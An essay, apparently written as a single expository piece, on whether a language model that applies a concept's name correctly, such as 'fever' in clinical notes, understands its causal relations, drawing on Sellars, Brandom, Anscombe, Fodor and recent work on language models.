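# Whether a language model that uses a concept's name correctly understands its causal relations

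## What the question asks

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can read a doctor's notes and correctly mark whether the patient had a fever. It can also define fever and write sensibly about it. Some philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists take these skills as good evidence that the model understands what fever is, what causes it and what it leads to. Others think a program could use the word this well with little or no understanding of fever.

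Language models can apply the names of symptoms accurately. In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) had four models read emergency department notes and mark which of eleven symptoms, such as "fever or chills", each patient had. They compared the models' marks with experts' using F1, a score that combines how many of a model's marks are right with how many of the true symptoms it finds. GPT-4, by now an old model, scored 91.4% across all the symptoms on 202 notes from a children's hospital in Boston and, with no further training, 94.0% on 308 notes from 21 emergency departments in Indiana. The diagnosis codes recorded for the same visits scored 45.1% and 26.9%. The task takes more than spotting a word, because notes also mention symptoms the patient may not have, for instance in advice on when to use an inhaler.

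A nurse who marked the notes this well would know more about fever than the marks require. She would know that an infection can cause a fever, that paracetamol can lower the fever without curing the infection, and that holding the thermometer to a radiator raises the reading without making the patient ill. In short, infection affects body temperature, and body temperature affects the thermometer reading. Knowing this, she can predict the result of an *intervention*, which means setting something from outside instead of just observing it. She can also judge a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different, such as the claim that a patient would not have had a fever last week if he had not caught flu. A *causal model* represents which things depend on which, so it can be used to answer questions about interventions.

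Marking most notes apparently requires no causal knowledge. A program that had learned which phrases go with which marks would do fine on "temp 39.4, shivering since last night". It would go wrong on a note saying that a radiator had heated the thermometer, where the reading is high but the right mark is "no fever". The amount of causal knowledge the job requires therefore depends on how unusual the cases are, and cases like this are rare in ordinary hospital notes.

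### Three kinds of correct use

A concept's *label* is the word or phrase that names it. Correct use of a label can mean identifying the cases it applies to, defining it, or using it properly in prose, and these are different skills.

A language model sorts cases by their descriptions. With fever, someone else has already taken the patient's temperature and chosen the words, which sometimes include the label itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, tested twelve small, freely available models on 1,000 short complaints from clinics in Wuhan. Their sample complaint begins "fever for 2 days", so a model could identify the fever by copying the word. Even so, the average F1 over six symptoms ranged from 0.89 for the best model to 0.00 for the worst, and one model's score varied between 0.63 and 0.85 depending on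 the wording of the instructions. Part of that spread may come from formatting errors, because the models had to answer in a fixed computer format and Zhang and colleagues counted a response as "no symptoms" when the software found no usable answer in it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use cognitive science's distinction between *performance*, which is what a system does on a test, and *competence*, which is the underlying ability. A model can fail a test despite having the ability, or pass without it.

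Defining a word takes a different skill from using it in running text. A good definition of fever mentions a body temperature above normal, usually because of an infection, so it already includes a causal relation. But a program can reproduce that definition word for word from a dictionary. A language model's training most directly exercises the second skill, using the word in running text. A model shows this skill when it writes that a fever "broke" in the night, or treats gold fever as something that doesn't need paracetamol.

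People who can use a concept's name correctly in one way can mostly use it correctly in others. Models are less dependable. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it, and calls such wrong answers *potemkins*. Anyone who cites correct use as evidence of understanding therefore has to say which kind of use they mean.

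### General relations and causal relations

Understanding what fever is generally like is different from understanding what it depends on. A *general relation* is one that holds for a kind in general, such as that birds have wings or that fevers come with infections. It allows exceptions, so a bird that has lost a wing does not refute it. In a *causal relation*, changing one thing would change another.

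Many facts, such as "infections cause fevers," are both general and causal. But a thinker can know the general fact and miss the causal one. Flu causes both fever and coughing, so people with flu and a fever generally cough too. Cough syrup does not reduce the fever, but someone who knew only that the two symptoms go together could not work that out. Fever and high thermometer readings also go together, and would do so whichever caused the other. Someone who knows only what accompanies fever cannot see why paracetamol lowers the reading but cooling the thermometer does not lower the fever.

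### How a language model learns

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the preceding ones, written P(next token | preceding tokens). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *weights*, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. It repeats this over websites, books, articles and computer code, often totaling trillions of words, according to Millière and Buckner.

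Most writers continue the sentence "She took paracetamol and her fever" with "fell" or "went down". A model that gives those words a high probability may have learned that paracetamol lowers fevers, or only that people tend to write those words there. We can't tell which from this prediction alone.

After this stage the model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers tune it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the usual process. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses. People also rate its outputs, and developers train it to produce more of what the raters prefer. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

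Today's leading models learn from more than text. Many take in images and sound, and developers also train them on tasks such as repairing software, where the model uses tools and receives the results. A model that changes a line of code and then reads that a test has failed has, in a small way, made an intervention, which it could not do just by reading about code. But it has never warmed a thermometer, and most of what it learned about fever came from writing. The term *text-trained system* fits any model whose knowledge comes mainly from predicting text, even if it also had other kinds of training.

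Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the argument that a program built to predict words only predicts words. This argument leaves out the later tuning, and the goal that shaped a system is not a full account of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar reply with a comparison to evolution, where the pressure simply to survive and reproduce has led to animals that guard territory and form social bonds. These replies seem right, but they only remove a reason to think that a text-trained system cannot grasp causal relations, without giving any reason to think that it does.

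In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, 51% of the 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) report the survey in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*.

### The inference from use to understanding

In full, the argument from correct use to causal understanding has four steps:

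1. The model uses the label correctly.
2. Whatever uses the label correctly has the concept.
3. Having the concept includes grasping its general and causal relations.
4. So the model grasps them.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows. Step 1 must be tested separately for each model and each kind of use. The philosophical problems are in steps 2 and 3.

Step 2, from correct use to having the concept, is appealing because it usually works for people. Someone who can define fever and pick out the feverish patients has nearly always had a fever or nursed someone with one. Mancoridis and colleagues deny that the step carries over to models. They argue that a short exam works on people because people misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, and models may misunderstand it in others. Mitchell and Krakauer share this doubt and describe how BERT, an early language model,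 came close to human scores on a test in which it had to pick the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove those cues, BERT did little better than guessing. BERT was small, and later models have passed much harder tests, so this result doesn't show that they rely on similar cues. Still, a model can score highly for reasons that someone used to testing people would not think to look for.

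Two other objections to step 2 are broader. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 (as summarised by Millière and Buckner) that step 2 fails for any system that learns from text alone, because such a system never connects words to the things they stand for. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that a word describes a thing only if something follows from applying it, so he would have rejected step 2 where a word is only used to sort things.

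Some people would accept step 2 because they think understanding consists in good performance. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, test that view on two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83% of the questions right. The other computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time, and gets 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. The first program understands falling better if performance is what counts, but the second does if understanding depends on what is inside the program, because its formula represents how distance depends on time. A language model could likewise mark fevers from a vast store of phrasings or from something like the nurse's picture, and the two methods might score the same on ordinary notes.

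Step 3, from having the concept to grasping its relations, is disputed. Mitchell and Krakauer accept it, at least for people. They see human concepts as mental models that contain causal knowledge and that people use to make predictions, reason about counterfactuals and act on the world. In early 2023 they also wrote that the AI systems of the time lacked these abilities, but that is no guide to current models. The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied step 3, holding that a thinker can have a concept of something without knowing what causes it or what it causes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) ranks understanding in tiers, from concepts through facts to principles. A model on the lowest tier can recognise the same thing under many descriptions, and if that is enough for having a concept, step 3 fails.

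Work by people sympathetic to language models also raises a problem for step 3. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer to real things because the model learned them from a community of speakers whose words already did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the idea with the Andromeda galaxy, which people can talk about without having seen it. Philosophers call this reliance on other speakers *deference*. It works even for speakers who know very little or have the facts wrong, so it doesn't support the claim that a model with the word "fever" knows what causes fevers.

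Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill come closest to accepting the whole argument. They think that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts and that text contains rich evidence of those relations, so good performance suggests that the model has learned them. Millière and Buckner object that it is unclear whether statistical patterns in text amount to these relations or only resemble them.

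Steps 2 and 3 work together only if "has the concept" means the same thing in both. *On Travelling Concepts* (Stokhof 2025) lists some of the things philosophers have taken concepts to be, among them mental representations, patterns of behaviour and linguistic expressions, so it is easy to shift from one meaning to another. If having the concept of fever requires only the ability to think of some patients as feverish, then sorting cases well and talking sensibly about fever may well be enough for step 2, but step 3 looks doubtful. If it requires knowing what lowers a fever and what lowers only the thermometer reading, then step 3 is true by definition, but step 2 needs evidence that correctly marked notes do not provide.

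A model may understand a concept's causal relations even if its correct use of the name is poor evidence that it does. It might have learned what causes fever from medical textbooks, for example, but not use that knowledge when it marks notes. It could also understand only some of the relations, and be right about paracetamol but wrong about the radiator. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating a cognitive ability as something a system either has at the human level or lacks altogether.

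## Labelling a thing and describing it

The best argument for step 3, the step from having a concept to grasping its relations, comes from Wilfrid Sellars. He starts from the difference between labelling a thing and describing it. Suppose a warehouse worker puts blue stickers on some crates. If nothing follows from a crate's having a blue sticker, the sticker merely labels it. But if the blue-stickered crates hold frozen food, we can infer from the sticker that the contents will spoil unless someone puts them in a freezer, so the sticker describes the crate. In *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and the Causal Modalities* (1958), Sellars wrote that words describe objects only because they place those objects in a "space of implications".

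A concept's name can be used to label a thing or to describe it. A program that marks hospital notes "fever" or "no fever", and does nothing else with the word, uses it only as a label, even if the marks are accurate and informative to a doctor. Sellars, whose view supports step 3, would therefore reject step 2 for such a program.

### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, develops Sellars's idea with the example of a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any person. A thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees is accurate too, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds, by rusting in some and not in others. Brandom thinks that none of them has a concept. The parrot, he says, doesn't understand how "That's red" bears on other claims. It doesn't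 treat the remark as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet" or implying "That's coloured". He agrees that the parrot, the thermostat and the iron lack awareness, but finds this unhelpful as an explanation because we would still have to explain what the awareness consists in.

This gives Brandom a test for having a concept, which is whether the speaker knows what follows from applying it and what would justify applying it. The knowledge is practical. A nurse needs to treat a hot forehead as some reason to say "fever", and to withdraw the word when she finds that the thermometer was lying on a radiator, but she doesn't need to recite any rules about fever. Philosophers call this view *inferentialism*, and it holds that a concept's content lies in these consequences and justifications. If so, nobody can have just one concept, because knowing what follows from "red" requires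 having others, such as "coloured".

Most of the inferences that matter here are what Brandom, following Sellars, calls *material inferences*, which are good because of what their words mean rather than because of their logical form. For example, we can infer from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and from seeing lightning now that we will hear thunder soon. A logician could make the second inference formally valid by adding the premise "if there is lightning, there will be thunder". Brandom replies that the only sign that someone accepts this unstated premise is that she treats the inference as good, so the premise explains nothing further.

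A speaker can pass this test with very little causal knowledge. The inferences from "scarlet" to "red" and from "red" to "coloured" involve no causes, and a speaker can make the thunder inference while being wrong about the cause. An electrical discharge causes both the flash and the thunder, but someone who believed that the flash caused the thunder would still expect thunder at the right moments. Inferentialism therefore needs a stricter test to support step 3 for causal relations.

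### Why the implications must cover what would have happened

The implications must also include counterfactual ones. Suppose every feverish patient on a ward wears a yellow wristband and nobody else does. Then "feverish" and "wearing a yellow wristband" apply to the same people, and anyone on the ward can safely infer either from the other. The two phrases still mean different things. If someone cut off a patient's wristband, the patient would still have a fever. We can see the difference only by asking about situations that haven't happened.

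*Concepts as Involving Laws and Inconceivable Without Them* (Sellars, 1948) opens with a passage from the philosopher C. I. Lewis on this point. Logicians write "everything that is φ is ψ" as (x)(φx ⊃ ψx). Lewis noticed that the formula could mean either that every *existing* thing with the first property has the second, or that every *thinkable* thing with the first property must have the second. Fever and wristbands imply each other only in the first sense. Lewis thought the second sense applied only where one property logically entails the other, as being scarlet entails being red.

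That would leave out the laws of nature, which cover more than what happens to be true of existing things but are not truths of logic. Sellars accounts for them by grouping possible worlds into families. Each family has its own basic properties, and the regularities among those properties are its laws. He sets this out in a 1950 manuscript, extracts of which Brandom (2019) reprints in *Passages from Sellars's "Outlines of a Philosophy of Language"*. On this view, a law can hold in every world of a family, including the ones that never became actual, without being a logical truth.

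*Modality and Normativity*, also by Brandom, traces the idea back to Kant and gives a more everyday example. To grasp the concept *cat*, one has to know that the cat could still have been on the mat if the lighting had been slightly different, but not if an asteroid had wiped out all life on earth. This is a little demanding if it requires a toddler to have explicit beliefs about asteroids, but more believable as a claim about practical knowledge. The toddler doesn't expect the cat to vanish when someone dims the lamp, and a creature that did would not have our concept of a cat.

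Sellars's 1948 and 1958 papers together suggest an argument like this:

1. A word describes things only if something follows from applying it. Otherwise it merely labels them.
2. Descriptive words that differ in meaning differ in what follows from applying them.
3. Words can differ in meaning and still apply to exactly the same actual things, so what follows must include what would hold in other possible circumstances.
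4. General implications that hold across possible circumstances are laws.
5. To have the concept that a descriptive word expresses is to have mastered the word's implications.
6. So having such a concept includes grasping laws.

In the 1948 paper, Sellars reaches the second premise by asking what makes the simplest properties, the ones we can't define in terms of any others, different from one another. He answers that we can tell each basic predicate from the rest by the part it plays in the laws. Saying that the properties differ because different things have them would risk being circular, because he has already said that things differ from one another by their properties.

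Premise 4 is about laws, and not every law is causal. A high thermometer reading usually means a fever, and would still do so with a different nurse or on a different day, but the reading does not cause the fever. However, *Modality and Normativity* also requires the thinker to separate changes that would make a difference from those that would not, and holding the thermometer to a radiator would make a difference. A thinker who could sort *every* such change correctly would in effect know how body temperature, radiators and thermometers depend on one another, but one who could sort only a few might know only that thermometers are usually right. The amount of causal knowledge the argument establishes therefore depends on how much mastery premise 5 requires.

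### Push, burn and infect

Elizabeth Anscombe argues in *Causality and Determination* (1971) that in learning to speak we learn to represent and apply many causal concepts, mostly through verbs that report what we see, such as "scrape", "push", "wet", "carry", "eat", "burn", "knock over" and "squash". We learn these verbs without first learning what causation is in general. A language that has them can add the word "cause" later.

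"She wet the towel" means that she did something that made the towel wet. A person who thought it meant only that she was standing nearby when the towel got wet would not understand the verb. If Anscombe is right, step 3 is true of such verbs even without Sellars's argument about laws.

Anscombe would have rejected part of his argument. She held that the central feature of causation is that the effect comes from the cause, and that no general law need link the two. Someone can see a match burn a finger without knowing any law about burning. So she gives us a reason to think that people who have the concept *burn* grasp a causal relation in particular cases, but not that they know what generally causes burns. Her list also consists of verbs, while "fever", "rust" and "sunk cost" are nouns, and it isn't obvious that someone who has learned "fever" has learned anything about causes in the same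 way.

Anscombe's argument applies only partly to a learner that has met these verbs in text alone. A language model can learn from patterns in text that knocking something over includes a result and that pushing it does not, since "he pushed the door, but it wouldn't move" is a normal sentence, whereas "he knocked the vase over, but it stayed upright" sounds like a contradiction. But Anscombe was talking about children who also learn to *apply* the verbs. The child sees someone push a cart and says so, and has usually pushed a few things herself. A learner that has only read about carts has done neither, so we cannot assume that it understands the verbs as the child does.

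Anscombe sets the verb "infect" apart from the others because we use it to state causal hypotheses rather than to report what we observe. Nobody watches a virus infect a person the way they watch a person push a cart, and most of us learned about infection from what others said or wrote, as a language model did. Saying what caused a fever is more like saying that a virus infected someone than that someone pushed a cart, so the model is at less of a disadvantage with fevers than with carts. It is still at some disadvantage, because people who learn about infection from a book can already talk about things that get carried, get in and do damage, and they learned those words partly by watching. Anscombe's examples don't settle whether someone could learn "infect" without first learning any causal verb by observation.

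### Which inferences count

Jerry Fodor denied step 3. He and Ernest Lepore attacked inferentialism in their book *Holism* (1992). If a concept consists of inferences, they asked, which ones must a person make to have it?

A person's concept can't depend on every inference they draw with it. A doctor who knows that some drugs cause fevers will draw inferences that a patient who doesn't know this won't. If every inference counted, the two would have different concepts of fever. They couldn't disagree about whether drugs cause fevers, because they would be talking about different things. And if the patient changed his mind about this, his concept of fever would change too.

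If only some inferences count, the inferentialist needs a way to pick them out. The traditional way is to separate truths by definition, such as that a fever is a raised body temperature, from facts about the world, such as that flu causes fevers. W. V. Quine argued in the 1950s that no principled line separates the two. As *Modality and Normativity* explains, part of his reason was that what follows from a claim depends on what else one believes. A reading of 39.4°C is evidence of fever only to someone who also believes that the thermometer works. Quine concluded that the smallest unit of meaning is a whole theory, which returns the inferentialist to the view that every inference counts.

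Fodor and Lepore also argued that inferences do not combine the way meanings do. We understand a new phrase by combining the meanings of its words. Yet "fever after a trip to Ghana" suggests malaria to a doctor, although neither "fever" nor "a trip to Ghana" does so alone. An inferentialist can answer that one doesn't need to think of malaria to understand the phrase. That seems right, but it assumes that we can already tell which inferences matter to meaning.

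*Modality and Normativity* adopts Sellars's reply to this problem. The inferences that belong to a concept are the *counterfactually robust* ones, meaning those that would still hold if circumstances were different in various ways. "It's copper, so it conducts electricity" is one of them. Even if every piece of copper in the house came from this drawer, "It's copper, so it came from this drawer" would not qualify, because it would fail if somebody put a copper pipe in the cellar. This separates laws from accidents, so the inferentialist no longer needs a line between definitions and facts. Sellars accepted that we would then have to do science to find out what the concept *copper* contains.

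The reply lets inferentialists separate the inferences that belong to a concept from those that don't, but it counts far too many as part of the concept. Nobody knows all the laws about copper, so if having the concept meant mastering them all, nobody would have it. Brandom writes in his chapter on the parrot that grasping a concept means mastering "at least some" of its inferential relations. We can then say that the laws determine what the concept contains and that each speaker knows part of it. The doctor and the patient can still disagree about drugs, because the same laws determine which of them is right.

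This seems the best version of inferentialism, but it weakens step 3. For centuries physicians wrongly blamed fevers on an imbalance of the body's fluids, but they knew that feverish patients felt hot, were ill and sometimes died. It would be strange to say that they had no concept of fever. If "at least some" relations are enough, then a thinker who has the concept must know something general about fevers, and probably something about what they do to people. But we cannot conclude that it knows any particular causal relation, such as that paracetamol lowers a fever without curing the infection.

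### Getting into and out of language

A language model trained only on text is almost the reverse of Brandom's parrot. It can usually say correctly whether something scarlet is red, or whether a thing can be red and green all over, but it has never seen a red thing. Sellars described this difference in a 1954 paper that compared using a language to playing a game. A player makes a *language-entry move* when she sees that something is red and says so, which is the only kind of move the parrot makes. She makes a *language-exit move* when she says "I'll open the window now" and opens it. She also moves from one sentence to another by inference, and a text-only model makes only these moves.

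Some people suspect that the model lacks even those and has only learned which words occur together. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, contrast today's models with older systems such as Word2vec, which rely on how often words occur near one another. "Red" and "green" occur in very similar surroundings, so such a system tends to treat them as alike, although the most important thing about them for Brandom's test is that each rules out the other. A model that has to predict the next word has a harder task. It can better continue "the ball is red all over, so it can't be" if it has learned what red excludes. This doesn't prove that the model draws an inference, but its training rewards more than learning which words occur together.

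Brandom argues that nobody can make reports without being able to make inferences, but he does not show, at least in that chapter, that making inferences requires being able to make reports. This leaves open whether the moves in between are enough. He even allows for theoretical concepts that people use only in inferences. Physicists had the concept of a neutrino long before anyone detected one, so a single word can express a concept without any entry move of its own. But the physicists had entry moves for plenty of other words, while a text-only model has none for any word.

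Sellars's 1950 manuscript seems at first to support the claim that a language model can understand the words it uses. In the extracts that Brandom reprints, Sellars says that every word gets its conceptual meaning from its role in a system of rule-governed behaviour. An observation word such as "red" also involves a trained response to what is in front of the speaker, and no rule of the language governs that response. One of his examples is a baby's "Daddie", which is a conditioned response before it is a word. If the response is added to the meaning rather than part of it, a model could have the meaning without the response.

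But Sellars sets a further condition in a paper on what he called pure pragmatics: a system of symbols as a whole can be an empirically meaningful language only if it can be *about* a world in which someone uses it. In the 1950 manuscript, he also distinguishes thinking of something, which takes only the right words, from being aware of it, which means "being confronted by the world". On this view, a model that lacks any entry moves might at best think about fevers but never be aware of one. Sellars was not writing about machines, and it would be a stretch to draw a firm conclusion about them from these remarks.

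Entries and exits matter to causal knowledge mainly as a way of checking it. A nurse who wonders whether the radiator raised the thermometer's reading can move the thermometer (an exit) and look again (an entry). A text-only model can only consult what people have written. But most of us know that paracetamol lowers fevers without having tested it, so never having checked a claim doesn't prove ignorance of it. Many of today's leading models can also check a little, since receiving an image is a kind of entry and using a tool is a kind of exit.

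### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) contains the best-known argument that the moves in between are not enough. In its thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

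The octopus can manage the small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, it can pass as B by replying with a vague compliment, although it does not know what a coconut or a rope is and could not build the device. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help because it cannot connect the words to the things. They take meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate, and conclude that no system can learn this relation from words alone.

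This has not held up as a prediction about what such systems can do. Bender and Koller tried a bear question on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and its answers were useless. Any current chatbot will give reasonable advice about bears and sticks, and can probably explain how the catapult works. The octopus had only overheard two people chatting, whereas language models are trained on text that includes survival guides and physics textbooks. So the bear example shows what goes wrong when a learner has seen too little relevant text, which is a different problem from having seen only text.

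Better advice does not refute the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller could say that the chatbot has merely found more useful sentences to send down the cable. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill reply that a word's meaning comes mostly from its *conceptual role*, which is how the speaker's internal state for the word relates to their other internal states. Meaning does not have to be a link to something outside language, since people understand words for things that do not exist and abstract words for things nobody can point to. The octopus might then have learned much of what "rope" means, if its internal state for "rope" is related in the right ways to its states for "pull", "tie" and "snap".

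For Brandom, the relations that matter are rules that speakers hold one another to, while for Piantadosi and Hill they are relations among states inside one thinker. Both accounts allow for causal knowledge. An octopus could work out from the messages that cutting the rope fires the catapult and that painting the rope doesn't. It would then know what the catapult's firing depends on, even if it had no idea what ropes look like. Bender and Koller are probably right that such an octopus is missing something important about ropes, but they have not shown that it is missing the causal relation.

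Piantadosi and Hill have not shown that any given model has learned the relation. They say that we can't infer conceptual roles from a model's design, training data or training objective, and have to look at how its internal states relate to one another. A good answer about the bear is evidence that the states are related in the right way, but other kinds of internal organisation could produce the same answer.

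### Making an inference and being committed to it

Suppose a model has a camera and a robot arm, and draws the same inferences about fever as the nurse does. Brandom would still question whether it is applying the concept of fever, because he thinks a reliable response does that only if it is a move in what he calls "a game of giving and asking for reasons". When the nurse says that a patient has a fever, she commits herself to defending the claim if a doctor challenges it, and she can't add that the patient's temperature is normal without taking something back.

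Sellars considered the view that material inferences are only "activated associations which mimic inference", but rejected it as an account of people. A sceptic would make a similar claim about language models, that "infection" brings up "fever" in the way that "salt" brings up "pepper", and that "therefore" is just another word that tends to appear between them.

We can look for commitment in what a model does. A model isn't treating a statement as a commitment if it says a patient has a fever and a few lines later calls the temperature normal without acknowledging the contradiction, or if it gives up a correct claim as soon as a user doubts it. Mancoridis and colleagues describe "potemkins", cases in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. These are also a problem for the model's defenders, because the model has failed to use its own definition as a premise. People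 do all of these things too, but we can usually get a person to see that she has contradicted herself, correct the mistake, and still have it right the next day.

Arai and Tsugawa are more hopeful. They think that Brandom's theory suits language models well, and that training on human ratings gives the models something like the social rules that it needs. In this training, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a scoring program to the choices by minimising

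L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))].

Here x is the user's request, y₁ is the response the rater preferred, y₂ is the other response, r is the score the program gives a response, and E is the average over the comparisons. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. L falls as the preferred responses score further above the others. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from what it would have written before.

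This looks a bit like adults correcting a child, except that a parent who says "no, that's a cat" tells the child what was wrong. If raters reliably prefer "paracetamol lowers the fever" to "paracetamol cures the infection", the model will tend to write the first. But the raters compare whole responses, and they may have preferred the first because it was shorter or more polite. The score doesn't record their reason. Brandom's game depends on distinguishing such reasons, because a false claim, an unsupported claim and a rude claim need different corrections.

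Arai and Tsugawa also argue against explaining language models' words by the conditions under which sentences are true. They find it counterintuitive that the models would then be producing language without meaning. Bender and Koller hold roughly that view, so this is hardly an objection to them. Arai and Tsugawa make a better point about Brandom's theory, which puts public rules of language before private mental content and so can apply to a model's sentences whether or not the model has a mind. This makes it easy to call the sentences meaningful, but it also makes their meaning poor evidence of understanding. If a hospital's chatbot tells a patient that 39.4°C is a fever, the sentence means what it would if a nurse said it, and the hospital is responsible for it, even if the chatbot doesn't understand what a fever is.

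Sellars sets a stricter condition for following a rule in his 1950 manuscript. He writes that a rule is a person's own only if it is "causally operative in his activity", so acting in a way that happens to fit the rule isn't enough. For a language model, the condition concerns what produces its answers. A model that marked notes using a store of phrasings would fail the condition even if every mark fitted the rule for "fever".

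## Having a concept without knowing its causal relations

Jerry Fodor disagreed with inferentialists because he thought a person must have a concept before she can infer anything with it. In *Having Concepts* (2004), he attacks the wider idea that having a concept consists in being able to sort things or draw inferences. On that idea, a person has the concept *tree* if she can pick out trees and can infer that an old woman who swallowed a tree swallowed something vegetable. Fodor thought that nearly every important English-speaking philosopher of mind in the twentieth century had wrongly believed some version of this.

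If he was right, step 3 fails, because having the concept of fever doesn't require knowing any particular fact about fevers. His arguments also cast doubt on step 2, the inference from correct use to having the concept, at least when correct use means sorting cases.

### Fodor's three arguments

One argument concerns which inferences a person must accept to have a concept, a problem Fodor and Ernest Lepore had already raised in *Holism*. In 2004 Fodor added that nobody has explained what would *make* it true that an inference belongs to a concept, so our trouble in telling which ones do isn't just a lack of evidence. Hume thought that complex concepts contain simpler ones, as *bachelor* might contain *unmarried*, but Fodor saw no reason to think that *bachelor* has parts at all. Sellars's appeal to counterfactually robust inferences supplies a principle for deciding which inferences belong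 to a concept, but it includes far too many.

Another argument, from Fodor, relies on the fact that concepts combine. If having the concept *dog* took the ability to tell any dog from anything else, Fodor says, only God would have it, since some dogs are too far away to see and others died long ago without a trace. So a sorting requirement can ask only that a person recognise good examples in good conditions. But good conditions for applying one concept can rule out good conditions for applying another. Blue things are easiest to recognise in broad daylight, while things that fly at night are easiest to recognise at night. Someone who can recognise both may therefore be unable to recognise a night-flying bluebird at any hour. Yet she can *think* about night-flying bluebirds as soon as she has the concepts that make up the phrase. Fodor concludes that having a concept can't be an ability to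 sort.

Fodor's argument works against the view that having *every* concept is an ability to sort things. It is weaker against a more modest view. On that view, a person must be able to recognise blue things to have the concept *blue*, but needs only the component concepts and an understanding of how they combine to have *night-flying bluebird*. Fodor needs another reason to reject this view.

His argument from circularity matters most for language models. Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. A person with the concept *thing that barks* but no concept of a dog could sort dogs from everything else perfectly. We could test her by asking about an imaginary dog that doesn't bark, but no such test exists for some pairs of concepts. Every possible triangle is also a closed figure with three sides, so sorting by angles and sorting by sides always give the same results, even though someone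 might have only one of the two concepts. Which concept a person is using depends on what she is sorting *by*, and she can sort by the concept *triangle* only if she already has it.

A model that marks hospital notes might likewise be sorting them by whether the patient has a fever, or by whether the notes contain the things doctors write about fevers. The note about the thermometer on the radiator could distinguish the two, but Fodor argues that having a concept does not consist in producing any set of correct marks.

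Fodor makes a parallel case about inference, using the word "and". The philosopher Christopher Peacocke had proposed that a person has the concept of conjunction if she finds certain inferences compelling because of their form: from "p and q" to p, from "p and q" to q, and from p together with q to "p and q". Fodor argues that "form" can't just mean the arrangement of the symbols, because the inferences are valid in virtue of what "and" means, and someone might accept them by reflex or because of a strange disease. If "form" means logical form, the person must already see the premise as a conjunction, so she has the concept before she draws the inference.

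An inferentialist could answer that learning to draw the inferences is the same thing as coming to understand the word, so neither comes first. Fodor expected this reply and wasn't persuaded by it, but he gives his opponents little reason to change their minds. His point about the reflex is stronger. A system that produces the right conclusions for the wrong reasons hasn't shown that it understands them, and sceptics make the same point about language models.

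### A link to the world

Fodor's positive view is that to have the concept *dog* is to be able to think about dogs "as such". He includes "as such" because a person might think about Granny's favourite animals, which happen to be dogs, without thinking of them as dogs.

This leaves open what makes a thought a thought about dogs. Fodor had an answer from earlier work, which Margolis (1998), in *How to Acquire a Concept*, sets out. The number of rings in a tree trunk carries information about the tree's age because the two reliably go together. In the same way, a person's concept *cat* is about cats because cats reliably cause her to use it. This can't be the whole story, since a crumpled bag on a dark night also reliably makes people think of a cat, and the concept is not about bags. So Fodor adds a condition. Call the law that links cats to the thought L₁, and the law that links crumpled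 bags to it L₂:

- If L₁ failed, L₂ would fail too, because the bag sets off the thought only by looking like a cat.
- If L₂ failed, say because the council put in better street lamps, L₁ would still hold.

The concept is about cats because its other links depend on its link to cats, and not the other way round. Philosophers call this *asymmetric dependence*.

Margolis compares a concept to a file with a label and some contents. On most theories, the contents determine the label, so a file counts as the *cat* file because it contains information about fur and whiskers. For Fodor, the file's link to cats determines the label, and the contents could be almost anything. His view explains how physicians who blamed fevers on an imbalance of the body's fluids could still have the concept of fever. Their files had very different contents from a modern nurse's, but fevers made them think of fever,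 just as they make the nurse think of it.

What a thinker believes still matters, because something has to sustain the link between a concept and the thing it refers to. Biology alone does not make protons cause thoughts of protons. A physicist thinks "proton" when she sees certain results because she believes a good deal of physics. On Fodor's view, those beliefs sustain the link without being part of the concept, and quite different beliefs could sustain it just as well. So in denying step 3, he denies only that having a concept requires any *particular* causal belief. Most concepts still require beliefs of some kind.

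### Three ways to acquire a concept

Margolis wanted to show that people could learn the sort of concepts Fodor describes, because critics had assumed they would have to be innate. He concentrates on natural kinds, such as bees and gold, and describes three ways someone might come to have the right link to a kind: by learning a scientific theory of it, by learning its typical appearance, or by relying on other people.

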